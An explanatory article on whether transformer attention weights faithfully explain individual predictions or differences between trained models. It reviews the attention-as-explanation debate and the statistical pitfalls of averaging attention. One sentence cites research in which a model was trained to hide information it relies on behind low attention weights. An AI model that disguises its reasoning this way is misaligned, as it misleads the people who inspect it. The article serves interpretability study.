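# Can average attention scores across layers explain why one trained model outperforms another?

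## What are attention weights, and what would they have to explain?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one token draws on another inside a transformer. A token is a unit of the model's input, such as a word, a piece of a word, or a small patch of an image. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and the design is now standard for large language models.

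A single image produces about 10 million attention weights in ViT-L, a large transformer for images, according to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024). That is too many to read individually, so researchers average them over parts of the network and a sample of inputs, then compare the averages of two trained models. Suppose the better model gives more weight to the picture in a visual puzzle. The claim that this is why it is better concerns a gap between two models, so it needs different evidence from a claim about how one model reached one answer.

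### How a transformer computes attention weights

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired". Here "it" refers to the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would refer to the road. One fixed vector for "it" can't represent both meanings, so attention mixes information from other tokens into the vector.

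The computation uses three matrices of numbers that the model learned in training. Multiplying a token's vector by each of them gives a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token whose vector the model is updating, the key represents a token as something to compare with that query, and the value carries what a token will contribute. For each token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every key: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then divides by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. This leaves one score per token. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the numbers are all positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. Finally, the model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. Vaswani and colleagues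 write the calculation for all tokens at once as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold one query, key or value per row.

In this example, the input is "Dinner was burnt", with one token per word, and the model is updating "burnt". The query for "burnt" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The table shows each step of the sum, using made-up keys and values.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √d | e to that power | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
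|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| was | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.489) |
| burnt | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (3, 1) | (0.270, 0.090) |
| Total | | | | 11.11 | 1 | | (0.935, 0.579) |

"Burnt" gives two thirds of its attention to "Dinner", about a quarter to "was" and 9% to itself, and the output is the vector (0.935, 0.579). Without the division by √d, the weights would have been 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large. They suspected that large dot products make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, which leaves almost no signal for adjusting the model's parameters during training.

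The word "score" has two meanings here. Jurafsky and Martin use it for the number that goes into the softmax, which for "Dinner" is 2. Other papers use "attention score" for the weight that comes out, which is 0.665. Researchers average these weights when they compare models.

In a model that generates text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of 0. The first token, "Dinner", therefore gives all its weight to itself.

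A head is one set of query, key and value matrices, and its attention map is the full table of weights it produces for one input. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. The original transformer had eight per attention block. It used vectors of 512 numbers, and each head's queries, keys and values had 64. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a single head would blend kinds of information that separate heads can keep apart. Their model had six layers for reading the input and six for writing the output. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual range today at 12 to 96 layers or more.

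### Where information comes from and what happens to it

The weights in the table show where "burnt" gets its information, but not what that information is. Changing the values changes the output but leaves the attention map the same. If the value for "Dinner" changes from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the output drops to (0.270, 0.579), and "Dinner" contributes nothing even though it still receives two thirds of the attention. If "Dinner" instead keeps its original value and the value for "burnt" becomes ten times as large, (30, 10), then "burnt" supplies 2.70 of the 3.37 in the first entry of the output with only 9% of the weight.

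*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point in general form. A head moves information from one token to another. Its query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and its value and output matrices separately determine what it reads from them and how it writes the result at the destination. The paper studies very small models without feed-forward blocks, but this algebra holds for the heads of any standard transformer.

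Two other parts of each layer also affect the outcome. The residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so nothing in the old vector disappears automatically. In the example, the attention output is added to the existing vector for "burnt", so its 9% attention weight on itself is a poor measure of how much of "burnt" survives the layer. After attention comes the feed-forward block, or MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position, and attention layers as moving and processing it between positions.

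In an input-reading layer of the original transformer, the published dimensions imply that the query and key matrices, which produce the attention weights, hold about a sixth of the parameters. The value and output matrices hold another sixth, and the feed-forward block holds two thirds. Parameter count doesn't measure importance, though, and Li and colleagues point out that applying the attention map is the only step at which information passes between tokens. A model therefore cannot use an image if it gives the image patches no weight, but giving them a lot of weight doesn't guarantee that it uses the information well.

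Attention weights also depend on the model's other computations. The tenth layer computes its queries and keys from vectors that the previous nine layers, including their feed-forward blocks, have already transformed. If two models have different attention maps in the tenth layer, the cause may be something that one of them does better in the third layer.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on a number-theory task, shows that a position's attention weight can differ greatly from its effect on the output. The model's input is a sequence of coefficients, one for each whole number, and the coefficients for the primes 11 and 13 receive the most attention across all layers. Activation patching, a method that replaces the model's internal values at one position and measures how the output changes, gives a different ranking. The prime 31 has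 the largest effect, although it receives almost no attention; 13 comes second, and 11 is not in the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime positions matter, but they were a bad guide to which primes matter most.

### Explaining one prediction

*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, distinguishes local explanations of individual predictions from global explanations of how a model makes predictions across data points. An attention heat map over a sentence is usually a local explanation. For example, when a classifier labels a film review negative, the highlighted words are supposed to show why.

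Such an explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the distinction that most later work uses, which it credits to earlier papers. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used.

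Human approval of an explanation therefore doesn't show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that certain parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers can test by erasing words. If the claim is right, erasing the words with the most weight should change the prediction, and erasing those with the least weight should not. The test's weakness is that it assumes different words contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. They also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful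 or unfaithful, because any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out and so will fail on some input. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have disputed since 2019 how well attention weights do on such tests. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how that dispute led researchers to move from looking at attention towards intervening on it.

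### Explaining a gap between two models

Suppose two models have the same architecture and one scores five points higher on a benchmark. To explain the gap, we have to identify a difference between the models and show that the scores depend on it. A faithful account of a single answer would not do this, and neither would a complete account of how the better model works.

The difference usually goes back to the training regime: the data, the objectives and the order of the stages. The 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin) describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in billions of words of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model answers problems in mathematics or logic, and training makes rewarded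 answers more likely.

Some regimes add a training stage. Researchers may fine-tune a model on an intermediate task before fine-tuning it on the target task, the one they care about. Or they may prepare a model for reinforcement learning with a cold start, a round of supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning examples.

These choices can matter a good deal. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks on one pretrained model, RoBERTa. Training first on common-sense questions about everyday situations (the Cosmos QA dataset) raised the average target score by 2.6 points, while training first on labelling words with grammatical categories lowered it by 9.9. Order can matter too. *Does the Order of Fine-tuning Matter and Why?* (Chen, Li and colleagues,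 2024) found gains of up to 6% and losses of up to 4% from different sequences of programming tasks, and examined attention as one possible reason.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues also note that a model may learn a skill from an intermediate task without that skill being what helps it on the target task. Similarly, a training stage may change a model's attention and raise its score without the change in attention causing the higher score.

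When researchers link attention to a performance gap, they may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Attention differs along with performance: the better model also has a different average attention.
2. Attention predicts performance: across many models, those with more attention to some group of tokens score higher.
3. The change in attention produces the gain: without it, the better model would lose some or all of its advantage.

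All three appear in *From Narrow to Panoramic Vision* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images. Models with a text-only cold start gave more attention to image tokens and reasoned better than models whose cold start included images. Across ten models, attention to the image relative to the system prompt correlated at 0.96 with average benchmark performance. Luo and colleagues conclude that the advantage of the text-only cold start "stems from attention reshaping".

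It is easy to show that attention differs along with performance, but that is weak evidence about what causes the difference in performance. Training normally adjusts all of a transformer's parameters together, so two models trained differently will differ in their value vectors and feed-forward blocks as well as in their attention. Anyone who measures only attention will miss those other differences.

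Prediction across many models is harder to achieve, since a coincidence between two models is unlikely to repeat in ten unrelated ones. It can also be useful whatever the cause, for instance to pick the most promising of several half-trained models. But a good training regime could both increase attention to the image and improve reasoning, and the correlation would be just as high if the attention did nothing for the reasoning. Readers may not ask for further evidence, because it sounds reasonable that a model would do better on visual puzzles by attending more to the image.

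To show that attention produces the gain, researchers have to change the attention, leave the rest of the model as it was, and measure performance again. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Grimsley and colleagues object that nobody can alter attention in a deep network while keeping all other variables fixed, because everything computed from it changes too. This seems too strict as a general rule. Attention can only affect an answer through later computations, so those have to be free to change. An experimenter can still hold fixed the parameters and whatever the model computed before the intervention.

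Attention may also explain only part of a difference in performance. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines vision-language models that solve some problems because they go through a series of hidden "latent" steps before answering. The experiment removed those steps and changed only how the answer tokens spread their attention over the image, keeping the total attention on the image constant. This recovered some of the correct answers lost by removing the steps, but even an ideal spread of attention recovered only 49–60% of them.

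## Do attention weights explain a single prediction?

Much of the evidence on this question dates from 2019 and comes from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state, which also carries information from the surrounding words. In the models studied, a single attention layer gave each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turned the weighted sum into a prediction. Because each word had only one weight, with no heads or layers to combine, a heat map of the weights seemed to explain the prediction.

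### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that a different set of weights should lead to a different prediction.

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They trained versions of it to classify film reviews (the SST and IMDB datasets), tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Other versions answered questions about CNN news stories and short artificial stories (bAbI), where each answer depends on one, two or three facts. Versions trained on SNLI judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

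Jain and Wallace used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay the same. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by each measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

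The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. Where a cell has several figures, each belongs to one class of answer.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (review sentences) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Drug reaction tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
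| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes (hospital summaries) | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia (hospital summaries) | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
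| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

None of the BiLSTM averages is above 0.47, and on the newsgroup posts attention was almost unrelated to importance. The simple model in the last column does much better. It processes each word separately before the attention layer, so the weight on a position applies only to that word. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "waste" may contain information from any word in the review. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing weakened the relationship between attention and importance.

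Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so a long text full of irrelevant words could lower it even if attention picked out the few words that matter. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and on every dataset except SNLI those two agreed with each other better than leave-one-out agreed with attention. They didn't treat either gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and they left open the possibility that attention agrees with them on the top few words.

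### Changing the weights and keeping the answer

In the paper's opening example, a BiLSTM scores a scathing film review at 0.01, which means almost certainly negative. The word "waste" has a high attention weight. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

They ran both tests on all their datasets. For the shuffling test, they randomly reassigned each text's weights to different positions 100 times and took the median change in the output. Many predictions barely changed, even where one word had received most of the attention. For the other test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon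 divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and at most 0.69. For a large number of texts, they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

The arithmetic of the model makes this less surprising. In a two-class task, the final layer in effect assigns a score s to each hidden state, and the prediction depends only on the average of those scores, weighted by attention:

α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

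Here α₁ to αₙ are the attention weights. Any other weights with the same weighted average give exactly the same prediction. The average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 words, and its 179 weights have to satisfy only two equations, one that fixes the weighted average and one that makes them sum to 1. If the BiLSTM has spread the sentiment across the review so that all the scores are similar, almost any weights will give a similar prediction.

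Suppose instead that one word has a score of 5 and gets 90% of the attention, while all the others have a score of −2. The weighted average is 4.3, and it stays there only if that word keeps 90% of the attention. Something like this probably explains the main exception that Jain and Wallace found. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the output, and they conjectured that a few words in those records were very strong evidence for the diagnosis.

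Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights correctly ranked the hidden states by importance to the prediction, ignoring how the network had computed those states from the words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

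In one set of models, the last attention layer gave a weight to each sentence. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision for 9.2% of the questions in the Yahoo Answers dataset, compared with 1.8% for a sentence chosen at random. So the weights carried some information about importance. But for at least 84% of texts in each of the four datasets, the decision stayed the same whichever of the two sentences was removed. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because documents are repetitive. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

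They therefore removed weights one after another, from the largest down, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient often took fewer still. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the last attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In some models, the weights of most words had to be removed before the decision changed, so an explanation listing those words would be very long.

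When Serrano and Smith trained models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the high correlations Jain and Wallace found for their simple model. Both results suggest that attention weights are more informative when the vectors they weight still represent individual words.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from swapping the weights. They argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, because attention provides *an* explanation, which doesn't have to be the only one. They also argued that the model learned to compute its attention weights together with everything else. Replacing them by hand, separately for each text, therefore breaks the link to the rest of the model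 that made them a possible explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class tasks from the original paper. In the simplest, they trained a BiLSTM that always spread its attention equally over the words. If it performs as well as the ordinary model, the task doesn't need attention and is of little use for testing whether attention can explain anything. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct.

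| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, equal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets as unsuitable and called SST borderline. This removes some of Jain and Wallace's most striking cases, including the newsgroup posts with correlations near zero. It also limits what anyone can claim for attention on such tasks, since an attention heat map can't explain much if the model does equally well without learned attention weights.

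Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights stayed much the same on SST but varied widely on Diabetes for patients without the diagnosis. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those patients were therefore less remarkable than they seemed. When anyone compares attention between two models, some of the difference may likewise be due to the starting values.

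In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the learned weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and made it combine the words using weights it had not learned itself. The last column of the next table uses weights from an adversary, a model they had trained to attend differently from the original.

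| Dataset | Equal weights | Classifier's own learned weights | Weights from the BiLSTM | Weights from the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The classifier did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary attention does tend to fall on words that are informative about the right answer. But this doesn't show whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. A BiLSTM could give "terrible" a high weight while its hidden states carried the same sentiment at every other position.

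Training the adversary was the fourth test, and it answered their own complaint about swapping weights by hand. They trained a complete model to minimise

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where λ sets how strongly training pushes the attention away from the original model's. The adversary has to produce its unusual weights itself, by a single method that works for every text. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that matched the original model's F1 score while their attention diverged from it by more than 0.4 on average, on the scale that ends at 0.69.

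On IMDB, the adversary in the table above scored 0.905 as a classifier of reviews, against 0.902 for the original, although their attention weights diverged by 0.615 on average. The simple classifier did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The adversary therefore performed as well as the original while attending to much less useful positions, presumably because its hidden states already contained the information it needed.

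Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. But they also show that Jain and Wallace's search exaggerated how easily attention can change, because it found new weights for each text separately. When one model has to handle all texts, moving its attention further from the original model's usually makes its predictions match the original's somewhat less accurately.

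### How good are the two objections?

Two different explanations of the same prediction can both be correct. Suppose a review calls a film dull and badly acted, and either remark alone would be enough for a negative prediction. A heat map that highlights "dull" and one that highlights "badly" would each identify a sufficient reason. Jain and Wallace concede that some of their alternative attention weights may also identify sufficient reasons.

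The film review with "waste" and "was" is harder to defend this way. "Was" isn't a reason to think a film is bad. Moving attention there leaves the score unchanged because the hidden state at "was" carries sentiment from elsewhere in the review, and the same may be true of the hidden state at "waste". If so, neither heat map reliably shows which words the sentiment came from. The original weights helped produce the prediction, but we can't conclude that attending to something else would have changed it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accept that if an explanation has to identify what was responsible for the output, the existence of very different weights that give the same prediction counts against attention.

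The objection to swapping weights applies to one question but not another. To test whether a particular prediction depends on its attention weights, we should hold the hidden states and the final layer fixed and change only the weights, as Jain and Wallace did. But to test whether a working model could have offered a different heat map for the same prediction, we need a trained adversary, because hand-made weights are poor evidence when the attention layer might never produce them. Such adversaries exist, so the objection improved the method and reduced the estimate of the effect but did not overturn the main finding.

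*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that a model can be trained to give little attention weight to certain information while still using it to make predictions.

### Tasks that need attention

All of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments, and most of the others so far, involve classifying a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that this choice had produced much of the disagreement. They compared such tasks with others that involve two texts, such as a question and a story, or a sentence and its translation. In one version they trained the model with equal attention weights from the start. In another they trained it normally and shuffled the learned weights afterwards. These are some of the results for recurrent models:

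| Task | Normal score | Change with equal weights in training | Change after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| AG News topics | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| SNLI (two sentences) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −67.8 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

The first four rows are percentages of correct answers. The translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

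Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, the weights depend only on that text, and the attention layer works like a gate that scales each word's contribution up or down. They argue that such weights don't reflect the model's reasoning. When there are two texts, the weights on one also depend on the other, so the model can give more weight to the words that matter to a particular question.

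In their SNLI model, however, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second sentence completely, and accuracy fell to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. This shows that the design needs its attention layer, but the layer can still give individual words misleading weights. Jain and Wallace's correlations for question answering, where the model also had to combine two texts, were among the lowest in their paper.

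Vashishth and colleagues provide better evidence from a test with human judges, who saw 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. The judges decided whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB film reviews, they found the original weights meaningful in 84% of cases. Shuffling made the weights mostly meaningless, but the model was still right 84% of the time. On bAbI stories, the judges found the original weights meaningful in 98.5% of cases, and shuffling reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original weights looked plausible on both datasets, but they were not faithful on IMDB, while the bAbI model did depend on them.

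### The evidence from transformers

A transformer computes the attention weights for each token from that token's own query, so the comparison with a simple gate no longer holds. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in two transformers, BERT and a translation model, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including the classification of single texts. This shows that transformers need their attention weights, but not that the tokens with the most weight matter most, which more recent experiments have tested directly.

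In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, attention weights were a poor guide to which primes affected the output of a model that sorts elliptic curves, a kind of equation, into two classes. Patching the position for the prime 31 between curves from opposite classes closed 3.4% of the gap between their outputs, although the prime's weight was below 0.01 in the attention head reported for comparison. Patching the position for the prime 11, which had a weight of 0.101 in the same head, closed less than 1% of the gap.

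These effects are averages over 200 pairs of curves, so they describe typical predictions and could miss exceptions. They are also all small, so no single coefficient decides the answer. The general preference for primes was much more consistent. Across 50 separately trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave more attention to primes than to other numbers. This makes mathematical sense because the coefficients for primes determine the rest.

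Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, studied ten models that answer questions about images. The task was to name the main object in a picture. Disabling one head at a time revealed little because other heads could compensate, so the researchers blocked the flow of image information through many different groups of heads and recorded the model's score for the correct word each time. They then used linear regression to estimate each head's contribution. For every model, these estimates accounted on average for more than 77% of the variation in the score.

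A head's contribution to the answer did not correlate significantly with its attention to the image. In LLaVA-family models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

Kim and colleagues then used the same method on individual image tokens in the LLaVA models, where attention did better. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a token's attention weight had a correlation of 0.70 with its contribution to the answer. This helps explain why using attention to discard unimportant tokens and save computation can work, but it leaves about half of the variation in importance unexplained. Many tokens with high weights made no difference to the answer. Some were probably attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention but carry little content, and others may have held information about the image that didn't help name the object. The study covers only this simple task, and its authors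 caution that reasoning about images may work differently.

### What researchers agree on and what depends on the definition

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 28 works that followed or related to the original debate, and found that researchers from different fields often didn't refer to each other's work. Few of the works examined multi-head attention, which transformers use. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that the two papers that started the debate rely mainly on experiments, which may explain why changing the task or model has mattered so much.

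Researchers broadly agree that attention weights contain some information about which parts of the input matter, but that a part's weight, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether a prediction depended on it. Serrano and Smith, who criticise the use of attention, call it a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who defend it, warn against expecting one true explanation from it. Kadem and Zheng regard attention maps as a source of hypotheses to be checked by ablation, which means removing part of the model and measuring the effect.

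Saliency methods are designed to show which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they may do this better than attention weights. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova argue that most people in the debate want to know which words mattered, usually to help a developer understand a model. Saliency methods score each input word by its effect on the output. They typically follow the whole computation from the input onwards, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. One such method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs that runs from a blank baseline to the actual text. Many saliency methods take little compute because they need no more than one forward and one backward pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients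 when they could use the gradients themselves.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods have their own weaknesses. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. A list of scores for single words also can't fully represent a decision that depends on how the words combine.

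Other researchers have tried to make attention weights explain predictions better. Some train models so that each hidden state stays closer to the word it represents, and others force attention onto fewer words. Bibal and colleagues report that the first approach made explanations more faithful, while the second made them agree less with other measures of importance, even though a short list of words looks easier to interpret. For transformers, other methods combine weights across layers or account for the size of the value vectors.

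In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) defend a version of attention as a faithful explanation. They argue that the formal arguments against it are mistaken, and they separate out an "efficient" part of the attention weights. They report that this part provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output on tasks that require context. Their claim is compatible with much of the earlier criticism because it covers only those tasks and a processed form of attention.

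The remaining disagreement is largely about what an explanation is for. Someone who wants to know what would have changed a prediction needs evidence that it depended on the highlighted words, and raw attention weights often don't provide that evidence. Someone who will accept any sufficient reason can accept different heat maps for the same answer. If the aim is to help people do a task, faithfulness may not matter much. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment in which people worked faster with highlights from attention trained for that purpose. A researcher who wants to understand a model's general behavior may learn something from attention even when it explains individual predictions badly. Bibal and colleagues describe studies in which particular heads in BERT consistently linked verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners.

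## What does averaging attention over heads and layers measure?

Attention weights that misrepresent individual predictions could still have a useful average, since the errors may cancel out over a large sample. But the average also depends on input length, the number of tokens in the chosen group and how softmax divides attention, which have little to do with how good a model is.

### Four ways to calculate it

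Take a model with L layers and H heads in each layer, and a sample of N inputs. Let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives token j in one head on one input. We choose a group G of tokens that receive attention, such as the tokens of an image, and a set Q of query tokens that give it, such as the words of a question. The attention mass of G in layer l is

Mₗ(G) = 1/(N·H·|Q|) × Σₓ Σₕ Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

where the sums run over inputs x, heads h, tokens i in Q and tokens j in G, and |Q| is the number of query tokens. (If that number varies, we average within each input first.) Averaging over layers gives

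M(G) = (M₁(G) + M₂(G) + … + M_L(G)) / L

Researchers also use three variations. The per-token average is M(G) divided by the number of tokens in G. The ratio M(G)/M(G′) compares two groups. For example, Luo and colleagues' visual attention score compares attention to the image with attention to the system prompt. A curve by layer shows each value from M₁(G) to M_L(G) separately.

These measures can rank two models differently by how much they attend to an image. In this made-up example, both models have two layers, but model B divides the image into smaller patches.

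| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 100 | 400 |
| Image mass in layer 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Image mass in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Image mass, average of both layers | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average per image token | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| System prompt mass, average of both layers | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Image mass ÷ system prompt mass | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Model B attends more to the image by attention mass, but model A attends more by both the per-token average and the ratio. The curves cross, so which model attends more also depends on the layer.

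If the measure is a ratio, it also matters whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose one head assigns 0.5 of its attention to the image and 0.01 to the system prompt, while another assigns 0.1 and 0.8. The average of the two heads' image-to-prompt ratios is about 25, but the ratio of their averages is 0.74. A single head with very little attention on the system prompt can dominate the average of the ratios.

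### Attention has a fixed total

The average over a whole attention map depends only on the number of tokens and the mask, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so a map for n tokens sums to n. Without a mask, the map has n × n entries, and their mean is n/n² = 1/n. For 500 tokens, that is 0.002 in every head of every such model, trained or untrained. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the mean over the permitted entries is 2/(n + 1).

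If one model gives a group of tokens a larger average share of its attention than another model does, its share for the rest of the input is smaller by the same amount. For example, if a better model gives 10 percentage points more of its attention to the image, it gives 10 points less to the text. We can't tell from the averages which difference helped, or whether either did.

We can't tell from average attention which scores changed before the softmax. Suppose the exponentials of the scores sum to 1 for the image tokens and 3 for the text tokens, so the image gets 25% of the attention. If training lowers the sum for the text to 1, the image gets 50%, although its own scores haven't changed.

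### Length, tokenisation and group size

If a token spreads its attention equally over n tokens, a group of g tokens receives g/n of it. An image that makes up 600 of the 1,000 tokens in an input would therefore get 60%. Cutting the same image into four times as many patches would raise its share to 86% and lower its per-token average from 0.0010 to 0.0004. If the model instead wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning after the original input, the image's share would fall to 30%. Two models that use different tokenisers or write answers of different lengths can therefore have different averages even if both spread their attention equally over all tokens.

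Dividing by the equal share corrects for some of this. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the attention each image token receives as a multiple of its equal share of the image's total. But in a left-to-right model, early tokens also tend to receive more attention because more tokens can attend to them. If each of 64 tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first token receives 7.4% of the attention on average, almost five times 1/64.

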